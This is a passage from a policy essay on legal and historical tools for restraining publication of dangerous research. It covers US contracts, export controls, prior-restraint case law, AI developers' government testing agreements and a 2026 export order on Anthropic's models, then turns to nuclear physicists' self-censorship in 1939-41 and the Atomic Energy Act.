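A company that breaches its contract can lose it and, if the government debars the company, all new federal contracts, generally for up to three years. That would be a serious threat to a company like Planet Labs, but it matters less to the largest AI developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, a small fraction of 1% of OpenAI's value at the time.

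Classified data creates a stronger duty. Employees who handle it need security clearances, sign lifelong secrecy agreements like Frank Snepp's, and can go to prison for disclosing it. What they write from secret sources can also be classified. If a developer used secret weapons data to test whether its model could help build a nerve agent, it could not later decide on its own to publish the detailed results. But the duty covers only the government's secrets, so the developer's own training methods do not become classified just because some of its staff hold clearances.

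### The exemption for fundamental research

American policy has favoured open publication of basic science since the Cold War. In 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson found that a significant amount of American technology was reaching the Soviet Union, but that little of it came through universities or open scientific communication.

Three years later the Reagan administration adopted the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189. Under this directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that thinks national security requires secrecy has to classify the work, and should decide whether to do so before it awards the funding. It may not impose any other restrictions except those set by statute.

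The directive does not allow a halfway measure like the DFARS clause in unclassified fundamental research, but contracting officers kept using it. COGR, an association of research universities, found in its survey *Restrictions on Research Awards* (2008) that the Defense Department was the largest source of troublesome clauses. It wanted this clause kept out of university contracts and warned that such restrictions could lead universities to refuse the work. That June, the department sent its agencies a memorandum on the subject, which the Association of American Universities posted as *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The clause's current exemption for fundamental research refers to that memorandum.

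Most work at an AI company falls outside the exemption. NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and distinguishes it from proprietary research and industrial development. An agency that funds a commercial developer can therefore usually require approval before publication without breaking its own policy.

A promise not to publish can change how the law treats the research. US export rules exempt research only if the researchers intend to publish it and have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The University of Rochester warns its staff that agreeing to a sponsor's publication limits can destroy the exemption. A developer that promised to withhold research involving a controlled technology could therefore bring that research under export control. It might then need licences to show the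 work to its own foreign employees, which it would not need if it planned to publish everything.

### Prior restraint and the Stanford case

Prior restraint is control over speech before publication, which Justice Stevens objected to in *Snepp*. American courts distrust it more than punishment after publication, because it keeps the public from seeing and judging the material. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court reserved prior restraint for exceptional cases, such as stopping a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, who voted with the majority, would have required proof that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country.

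Few papers on AI training methods would meet Stewart's standard, because their readers would have to assemble chips, data and staff and train a system before they could do any harm. The government would have a better case against instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw in a power grid.

An agency can try to avoid the doctrine by writing the restraint into a contract. In August 1989 the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a federal research agency, invited proposals for a five-year study of an artificial heart. It planned to pay two universities about $1.5 million each. The contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings, and allowed the contracting officer to block publication. If the researchers disputed the decision, the same officer had another 60 days to rule on their claim before they could go to court.

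Stanford University wanted the work but objected to the clause. After negotiations failed, the institute withdrew the contract and a week later gave it to St. Louis University Medical Center, which apparently did not object. Stanford sued and won. In *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), Judge Harold Greene of the US District Court for the District of Columbia held that the clause was a prior restraint, that even a temporary ban counts as one, and that the First Amendment protects scientific speech as it does political speech. The government conceded that it could not have imposed such a rule on scientists it did not fund, so Greene had to decide whether the funding made a difference.

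A few months earlier, the Supreme Court had decided a similar question in *Rust v. Sullivan*, which let the government bar staff at federally funded family-planning clinics from discussing abortion with patients. Greene found two differences. The clinic staff could still speak freely in work outside the funded programme, whereas the Stanford scientists could not discuss their results at any time, whoever was paying them. The Supreme Court had also treated universities differently, limiting the government's power to control their speech through vague or overbroad conditions.

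Greene found the heart institute's conditions vague and overbroad. They let the officer block "preliminary unvalidated findings" that might lead to mistaken conclusions and threaten public health, or that might harm the agency. Greene asked how likely the threat had to be, and who would decide whether a conclusion was mistaken, since the officer was not a scientist. Under such rules, a careful researcher would publish only what the officer had cleared. Greene ordered the government to give Stanford the contract without the clause.

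A publication contract for AI could fail for the same reason. A clause covering "findings that could enable misuse" would be no clearer than the language Greene rejected, and a developer that had signed it willingly could later ask a court to strike it down so it could publish. A clause that named the subjects, set a test for danger and covered only results from the funded project would be more likely to survive. The government also has a stronger case under *Snepp* where it has entrusted someone with secrets. A company could not rely on the special protection for universities, and *Stanford* does not bind other courts because it is a trial court's decision.

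### What AI developers have agreed to

The federal centre that tests advanced AI is part of the Commerce Department. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the U.S. AI Safety Institute in August 2024. NIST, the standards agency that housed the institute, announced the agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memorandums gave the institute access to major new models before and after their release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. The institute also planned to suggest safety improvements. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes such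 memorandums as not legally binding, so a court would probably not have enforced them.

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes testing before and after release, sometimes in classified settings. Developers frequently give testers models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that the testers can see what the models can do. By the time of these agreements, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continued under updated memorandums, a Commerce Department spokesperson told Axios in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

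None of these descriptions includes a limit on publishing training methods, code or weights. The developers agreed to show things to the government, but the announced terms would not stop one from publishing a method even after a test found its model dangerous. According to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), officials were not blocking the release of models under the May agreements, although their reviews could influence how and when a model came out. A developer might, however, be unable to publish findings from classified tests that drew on secret data.

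The tests could still determine when a promise to restrict publication takes effect, because they give an outside body evidence that a system has become dangerous. But the government has not said which results should lead to which restrictions. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies this missing standard as the main gap in the system, since the centre can already run tests.

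The Energy Department's Genesis Mission is a larger exchange. President Trump ordered the department in November 2025 to use AI and government data to speed up scientific research. *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump’s science directives* (Long, 2025) reports that 24 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed memorandums of understanding that December to advance the mission. No specific duty to withhold research is publicly known.

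Trump's order indicates what later agreements might contain. It directs the department to draw up standard terms for sharing data and models, and to make outside partners comply with classification and export-control rules. Such terms would restrict what a partner could reveal about the government's data, but they would cover a training method the partner devised on its own computers only if the partner agreed. If the department wanted such a promise, it could probably obtain one in exchange for scarce data or computing time.

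### The order of 12 June 2026

In early June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for testing the most advanced models. Developers could offer a model to the government for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. Within two weeks, the government had begun using compulsory measures.

The dispute began when a researcher at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) in Anthropic's new Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the report to the government. Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened next. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version as told by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the jailbreak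 or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the technique had exposed a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. The company also said the government had given it only verbal evidence of the problem.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction applied inside the United States as well as abroad, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it shut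 down both models for everyone.

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the department sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public notice and comment that normally precede a new regulation. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains, but an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

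The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require licences where an item might reach foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown finds both uses new. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of software as not subject to export controls if no code or technology was transferred. A bill then before Congress would have given the department power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought it lacked that power.

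Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, soon sued to overturn the order. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of the House of Representatives sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted.

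On 26 June, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. Anthropic could again provide it to organisations on an approved list, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

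The department withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. As in the CAISI agreements, none of the commitments Sobhan lists concerns the publication of research.

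The voluntary system has continued since then, largely in secret. The White House completed its framework for testing models in August but had not released it by 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). In November the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

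### Could a developer escape control by publishing?

The June order concerned access to a running model, which customers queried while the weights stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. A government can cut off or restore that kind of access at any time, as this one did within three weeks, but it can't do the same for weights or training methods that a developer has published.

Unclassified technology or software generally falls outside US export rules once its owner has "published" it, which means making it available to the public without restrictions on its further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. For many years the Commerce Department advised scientists, in guidance printed with the rules, that they needed no licence to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal for publication, because publication would make the research public.

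The exemption has shaped AI policy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the export control list but left out published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and does not enforce it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that nobody can practically contain a model's global distribution once its weights are public.

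If Anthropic had posted the weights of Fable 5 online on 13 June, the model would no longer have been a controlled item under the ordinary rules, and foreigners could have run it without a licence. The government could have replied that Lutnick's letter required a licence for any export, and that the upload was an export. The old guidance on journal papers supports the company's position, but no court has applied it to a model that the department had just placed under control.

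The government could also narrow the exemption, which already excludes some encryption software and any computer files that a machine can use directly to make guns. Excluding model weights would raise the constitutional question from the Bernstein case, in which a judge treated encryption code as speech. Weights would be harder to defend as speech than code, because people don't read billions of numbers to learn an idea. A scientific paper would be the hardest for the government to stop, unless a special statute such as the nuclear secrecy law applied or the paper disclosed an invention under a patent secrecy order.

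Anthropic had a strong commercial reason not to try this, since it sells access to its models. The government could also have retaliated against Anthropic's other products. A developer has more reason to try it if it earns little from selling access, or if the training method has lost its commercial value.

The exemption for published information makes sense for ordinary science, since nobody gains from controlling what everyone can read, but it gives developers of dangerous AI an incentive to publish. A company that keeps its weights private and monitors its users may need a licence, while one that releases the same weights to everyone may not. Breaking a promise not to publish would also free a developer from regulation.

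On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. The draft exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. New open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing procedure, which suggests that a developer could not avoid control by being the first to publish. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

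| What the developer does | Ordinary US export rules | US order of 12 June 2026 | China's October 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets foreign customers use the model online | Traditionally free | Licence needed | Outside the draft |
| Sends the weights privately to a foreign partner | Mostly free, since the 2025 rule is not enforced | Licence needed | Licence needed for restricted models |
| Posts the weights for anyone to download | Free | Disputable | Simplified licence, it appears, for a first release |

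The Chinese approach is closer to what enforcing a publication promise requires, because it focuses on transfers of the technology and does not regulate remote use. But it is only a draft, and the ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable.

### The government as enforcer

The June order showed that a government can quickly impose large losses on a developer. Anthropic lost two flagship products within hours, without a court hearing, and could not sell general access to them for more than two weeks. Deliberate violations of export law can bring fines of up to $1 million each and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. Executives would fear these penalties more than the loss of any private bond. Anthropic couldn't cancel the order, and the government could have sent the same letter to its American rivals, whereas a contract between a developer and a charity can't bind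 the developer's rivals.

The government chose not to send other developers a similar order. Rozenshtein cites reports that officials had no plans for such controls on other models with comparable abilities. OpenAI did limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, but at the government's request. Some observers suspected that the government was singling Anthropic out because of an earlier quarrel. Anthropic had resisted demands to loosen its safeguards on military use, and in February the Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the department had been right to expel Anthropic.

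That doesn't prove the government acted out of spite. Commerce had a reported security flaw to deal with, and it lifted the controls after less than three weeks. But the suspicion adds to the worry, raised by the satellite pictures, that officials will also use a power over publication when publication isn't dangerous.

The June dispute also showed that there is no agreed test for when a government should control a model. Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under an incremental-risk approach, officials ask whether the model would let an adversary do something that existing systems do not already allow. Under a capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it. Anthropic defended itself on incremental-risk grounds, arguing that rival models could find the same flaws. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the capability-based approach, because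 nobody can recall a capability after it has spread, but warns that it could cover nearly every advanced model.

A publication promise can also be tied to either incremental risk or capability. Under the incremental approach, a developer could publish its method as soon as a rival had published an equivalent one. That is sensible if the two methods are equivalent, but it gives the developer a reason to exaggerate their similarity. A capability-based trigger is harder to evade, but it may stop a developer from publishing even when secrecy no longer protects anyone. Incremental risk seems the better basis for releasing a developer from its promise, provided that someone other than the developer compares the methods.

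Government policy may also change before the promise falls due. The Trump administration abandoned controls on weights in May 2025, imposed far broader ones on two models in June 2026, and withdrew those 18 days later. The testing centre has been unstable too. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, was reportedly pushed out as its director after four days. In November, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A promise that depends on such a body's judgement could change meaning with each administration, or even during one.

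The government also wants to use AI itself. The Washington Examiner reported that, at the time of the May testing agreements, the Pentagon was making deals with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to use their models in classified systems. According to Reddie, government agencies and large American companies were among the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 when Lutnick eased the order on it. Officials with these interests might keep a developer from publishing a dangerous method while insisting that it share the method with the military. They may prefer that other material be published. The administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 encourages American developers to release open models, so the government might support a developer that wanted to break a promise not to release weights.

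Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for a government power to block dangerous models just days before the order arrived. His conditions, as Rozenshtein describes them, included third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism. A law of that kind would have to state publicly what triggers it and apply to every developer that met those criteria. It would also need to cover publication explicitly, since a company barred only from selling access could still give the weights away.

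Outsiders can also challenge a government more easily for restricting too much than for restricting too little. Legion LegalTech could go to court because the June order had cut off a service it was using. If officials allowed a developer to publish a dangerous method, someone who feared a future attack would have much more trouble showing a personal injury. Unless a statute gives such people the right to sue, officials decide whether to enforce.

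## Did restraint on publication work in nuclear research?

Physicists tried to keep nuclear research out of print before any government asked them to. Their attempt in spring 1939 failed within weeks because a laboratory in Paris refused to join. A committee of American scientists was much more successful in 1940. After the war, Congress passed a law under which even a private person's discovery can be secret.

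### The agreement that one laboratory refused

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. If each split released two or more new neutrons, those could split more nuclei in a chain reaction, and a large enough mass of uranium might explode. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had taken refuge in New York, had worried about such a reaction for more than five years. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard had suggested in 1935 that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists considered secrecy alien to science.

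On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission. He explained the danger and said he would cable if American physicists agreed on any steps. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi mentioned his own fission experiments but not secrecy, so the French could reasonably expect him to publish. No cable had come by mid-March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

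The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but accepted the majority's view and asked the journal to delay publication. When he saw the French note, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself.

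On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Halban's, cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists supported the plan, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. Niels Bohr agreed to ask his institute in Copenhagen to wait, although he doubted the plan would work.

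The French answered in early April that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from the Carnegie experiments. Those stray neutrons were released some seconds after fission and revealed little about a chain reaction. Szilard explained this and asked again, but Joliot replied that his opinion was "to publish now".

Joliot believed in open science on principle, and his group thought nuclear power stations were much closer than bombs. They also feared losing the credit that would bring them money for that work. As far as the group knew, the pact was the idea of two refugees on the fringe of Columbia's physics department, and the group could hardly believe everyone would keep it. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, gives a narrower reason: one American letter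 had appeared in the *Physical Review* before everyone had joined. Weart's version is more convincing because it draws on the cables and the recollections of the French team.

Szilard was asking for a conditional promise, in which each laboratory would stay silent as long as all the others did. Such promises become more fragile as the group grows. Suppose a laboratory thinks each of six others is 90% likely to keep quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all six do so is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Let q be that chance, V what the laboratory gains if secrecy succeeds, and L what it loses if it stays silent and someone else publishes first. Silence is worthwhile only if

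qV > (1 − q)L, which means q > L / (V + L).

If losing the credit would hurt a laboratory twice as much as successful secrecy would help it, it would wait only if q, the chance that all the others keep quiet, exceeded 67%. At 53%, even a laboratory that sincerely preferred secrecy would publish. If it thought each of the others 94% likely to keep quiet, q would rise to 69% and it would wait. Weart suggests that the French might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them about it.

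Szilard also thought the Americans could put pressure on Joliot by continuing to withhold their papers. They could read his results while he could not read theirs, so he would have to agree to withhold his own. George Pegram, the senior Columbia physicist whom the group had asked to decide, thought secrecy was hopeless after the French reply, and the Americans published their papers.

On 22 April the French published an estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Governments quickly heard about it (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986, *Nuclear Fission*). On 24 April, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive. The education ministry, which had received a separate warning from Göttingen, held a conference on 29 April, and the conference's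 chairman banned the export of uranium compounds. The paper also prompted research in Britain and the Soviet Union.

The pact would probably not have kept Germany out of the field for long. German chemists had discovered fission, and in June 1939 the Berlin physicist Siegfried Flügge published a calculation that a chain reaction could consume all the available uranium in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Bohr, Fermi and the French also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four countries would stay out of German hands. But only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing these neutron experiments in early 1939, so if both had withheld their results, they might have delayed the official programmes by some months.

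### How the Reference Committee worked

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but those in the neutral United States continued. By October almost a hundred articles on fission had appeared worldwide, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*. Szilard asked the government's new uranium committee to organise secrecy. He suggested paying young physicists extra if they withheld a paper, since they were giving up a chance to make their names. By 27 April 1940, the only response he had received was an admiral's suggestion that the physicists censor themselves.

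Szilard had already begun to do so. In February he had sent the *Physical Review* a long paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the editor not to print it yet. He persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student who worked with Fermi, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had also found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons. Graphite is a form of carbon, so this made it a promising moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to make them split uranium more easily. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the measurement secret, Fermi lost his temper. This time Pegram took Szilard's side, and Fermi did not publish.

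In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that ordinary uranium, bombarded with neutrons, would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. Szilard implied in his reply that an official move towards secrecy was under way, and Turner asked the journal to delay the paper. The element was plutonium, which the United States later used in the Nagasaki bomb.

This informal system worked only if Szilard heard about a paper in time. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley reporting the discovery of element 93, now called neptunium. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron it becomes uranium-239, which decays into neptunium and then into plutonium. McMillan and Abelson had therefore published the first step of the process that Turner had agreed to keep quiet about. They had not seen its connection with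 fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the letter's publication.

Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, replaced personal appeals with a censorship committee. He proposed it at a meeting of the National Research Council, which advised the government on science. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April 1940, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. On either date, the committee was too new to stop the Berkeley letter. In AIP's *Gregory Breit* (1975), a summary of an interview, Breit recalls that some people at the meeting were sceptical. He described his own panel as dealing with isotopes, to avoid mentioning uranium, and left Szilard off it because of prejudice against him.

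An editor who was unsure about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, the Princeton mathematician who chaired the full Reference Committee. Breit usually circulated it to the other five members of the uranium panel, Jesse Beams, Lyman Briggs, George Pegram, Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner. They decided whether the journal should print it, and Breit told the editor. They let harmless papers through and planned to circulate sensitive ones to a small number of researchers. Within a year, 237 journals in every field related to national defence were cooperating with the Reference Committee.

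Authors had to wait to publish, but they still received credit for their work. Breit intended to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. This worked for the discoverers of plutonium, who sent their first evidence to the *Physical Review* in January 1941. *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946) appeared with a note giving the date the journal had received it and explaining that its authors had voluntarily withheld it. Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

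Their letter was one of 18 letters and articles that the journal's editor, John Tate, prepared for release in March 1946. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes Tate's correspondence with Richard Tolman, who had led the bomb project's committee on declassification. Tolman told him that authors and editors had no legal duty to consult anyone before publishing such a paper, although the espionage law made it prudent to ask.

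The Smyth Report congratulates American scientists on their "complete cooperation". Nobody could have known that it was complete, because editors forwarded only the papers they had doubts about. The number of papers sent to the committee also fell almost to zero as physicists joined the war effort, so the committee was not solely responsible for the silence. Still, American publication on nuclear physics almost ceased, and neither Weart nor the Smyth Report mentions an important American fission paper that was published after the system began.

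### What silence kept from Germany

The strongest claim that the physicists' silence worked concerns Fermi's unpublished carbon measurement. In January 1941 Walther Bothe tested German graphite in Heidelberg and concluded that carbon could hardly serve as a moderator. The German project relied instead on heavy water and never had enough of it. Weart thinks that if Fermi's figure had been public, the course of the war "might conceivably have been changed".

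In the older account, Bothe made a mistake. *Piles of piles* (2020) notes that he found a diffusion length, a measure of how far neutrons travel through the material, of about 35 centimetres, when the correct value was about 50. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, blame the graphite. They recalculated the wartime results using modern data, and their figures for neutron absorption are 3.2 millibarns for pure carbon, 4.1 for the best American graphite and 7.7 for the Siemens graphite that Bothe used. The Siemens graphite contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly. American manufacturers had access to exceptionally pure petroleum coke, while Germany's imports of American coke had stopped in January 1940. Park and colleagues conclude that Bothe was right to consider German graphite impractical.

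This weakens Weart's claim but doesn't refute it. Bothe thought carbon itself caused most of the absorption, so he had little reason to look for cleaner graphite. Fermi's figure would have shown him that impurities were the cause. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron some months later, but Bothe apparently never learned of this directly. Even with both results, Germany would have had to produce much purer graphite from worsening wartime supplies. Secrecy may have discouraged the Germans from trying, but it probably wasn't what kept them from building a working reactor.

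Withholding Turner's paper achieved less. In a wartime lecture quoted in *From the Discovery of Nuclear Fission to the Atomic Bomb*, Werner Heisenberg credited his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker with the idea that a reactor would produce element 94, probably a powerful explosive. Both men insisted after the war that they had understood this, but *Plutoniumbombe und zivile Atomkraft* (Schäfer 2013) explains that by then they had their scientific reputations to defend. The lecture is better evidence because Heisenberg gave it before he had that motive.

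### Silence as a signal

The lack of new papers was itself a clue to secret work. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving as an air force lieutenant, kept up with uranium research whenever he could. According to the encyclopedia entry *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he noticed that foreign articles on uranium, which had appeared regularly before the war, had stopped. He concluded that other countries had made the work secret because they were building an atomic bomb. In 1941 and 1942 he wrote about it to scientists and officials, and eventually to Stalin.

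In 1940, Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, a participant in the Soviet project, as recalling that the lack of any American response to this discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were working on a bomb.

This inference probably didn't start the Soviet project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen the letter. Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies* attributes the Kremlin's interest to secret intelligence. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian describes how a spy's copy of a British report on the feasibility of a bomb reached Moscow in October 1941. The Soviets did nothing with it at first. German troops were approaching Moscow, and Lavrenty Beria, who ran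 the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered work to begin in September 1942, after more intelligence arrived. An expert could infer from the silence that a secret project existed, but the spies supplied the technical details.

Soviet scientists had also learned a lot from papers published before the silence. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) argued that recent research, most of it published abroad, pointed to a chain reaction in one type of uranium. Holloway adds that two other Soviet physicists used a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Britain, when they calculated that a bomb would need about ten kilograms of material. Peierls had hesitated to publish the paper, but went ahead because he thought that ordinary uranium was very unlikely to sustain a chain reaction and that separating enough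 uranium-235, the rare type that splits easily, was improbable. Within about a year, in 1940, he and Otto Frisch realised that a few kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, so his reason for thinking the paper harmless no longer held.

Americans made little effort to hide the censorship. TIME's *Science Hush Hushed* (1942) reported that technical journals had become as much as 50% thinner. Another wartime item in TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" of all American scientific publications and the *Physical Review*'s cut from two issues a month to one.

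An AI developer would send a similar signal if it publicly promised to stop publishing on a subject once a test revealed a dangerous ability. When it stopped, rivals would learn that the ability exists and roughly where to look for it. The Reference Committee reduced this problem a little by covering every field of military interest. A developer could likewise delay all its papers on a broad range of subjects, starting well before a test reveals anything dangerous. Trade secrecy also helps hide the signal, because outsiders can't tell whether the developer withheld a paper for safety or for commercial reasons. But that also makes it harder for them to check whether the developer is keeping its promise.

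### Secret from birth

In 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which created Restricted Data, a category of information that *A tale of openness and secrecy* (Wellerstein, 2012) calls "new and sweeping". The current version of the Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of plutonium or enriched uranium, and on the use of those materials to produce energy. Data leave the category only when the government removes them.

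Ordinary classification begins when an official decides that information under the government's control should be secret. The definition of Restricted Data requires no such decision and does not depend on who produced the data. On the government's reading, a weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a secret document. Lawyers call this "born secret". Anyone who discloses Restricted Data with reason to believe that this will harm the United States or help a foreign country can go to prison for up to ten years. The government can also ask a court to prevent the disclosure.

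Unlike a contract, the Act binds people who never agreed to it, and no private party can release them. Three disputes over privately produced information show that the outcome depends heavily on whether the owner needs something from the government.

KMS Fusion, a company in Ann Arbor, Michigan, wanted to generate energy by firing lasers at tiny pellets of hydrogen fuel. The lasers have to compress each pellet until its atoms fuse, which involves some of the same physics as a hydrogen bomb, so the Atomic Energy Commission regarded much of the work as Restricted Data. The company's chief scientist, Keith Brueckner, had also advised the Commission, so it was hard to establish where his ideas had come from. In 1971 KMS signed a contract that let it continue at its own expense under the Commission's secrecy rules. It accepted those rules because it could not safely continue without the Commission's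 permission. In May 1974 KMS became the first to produce fusion by compressing a pellet with lasers. It later ran short of private money and came to depend on government contracts.

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland, who had worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Energy Department learned of the article and asked the editors to remove the technical details. They refused, and the government sued. In March Judge Robert Warren issued a preliminary injunction, a rare case of prior restraint against the American press. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide to the bomb, but thought it might help a country build one sooner.

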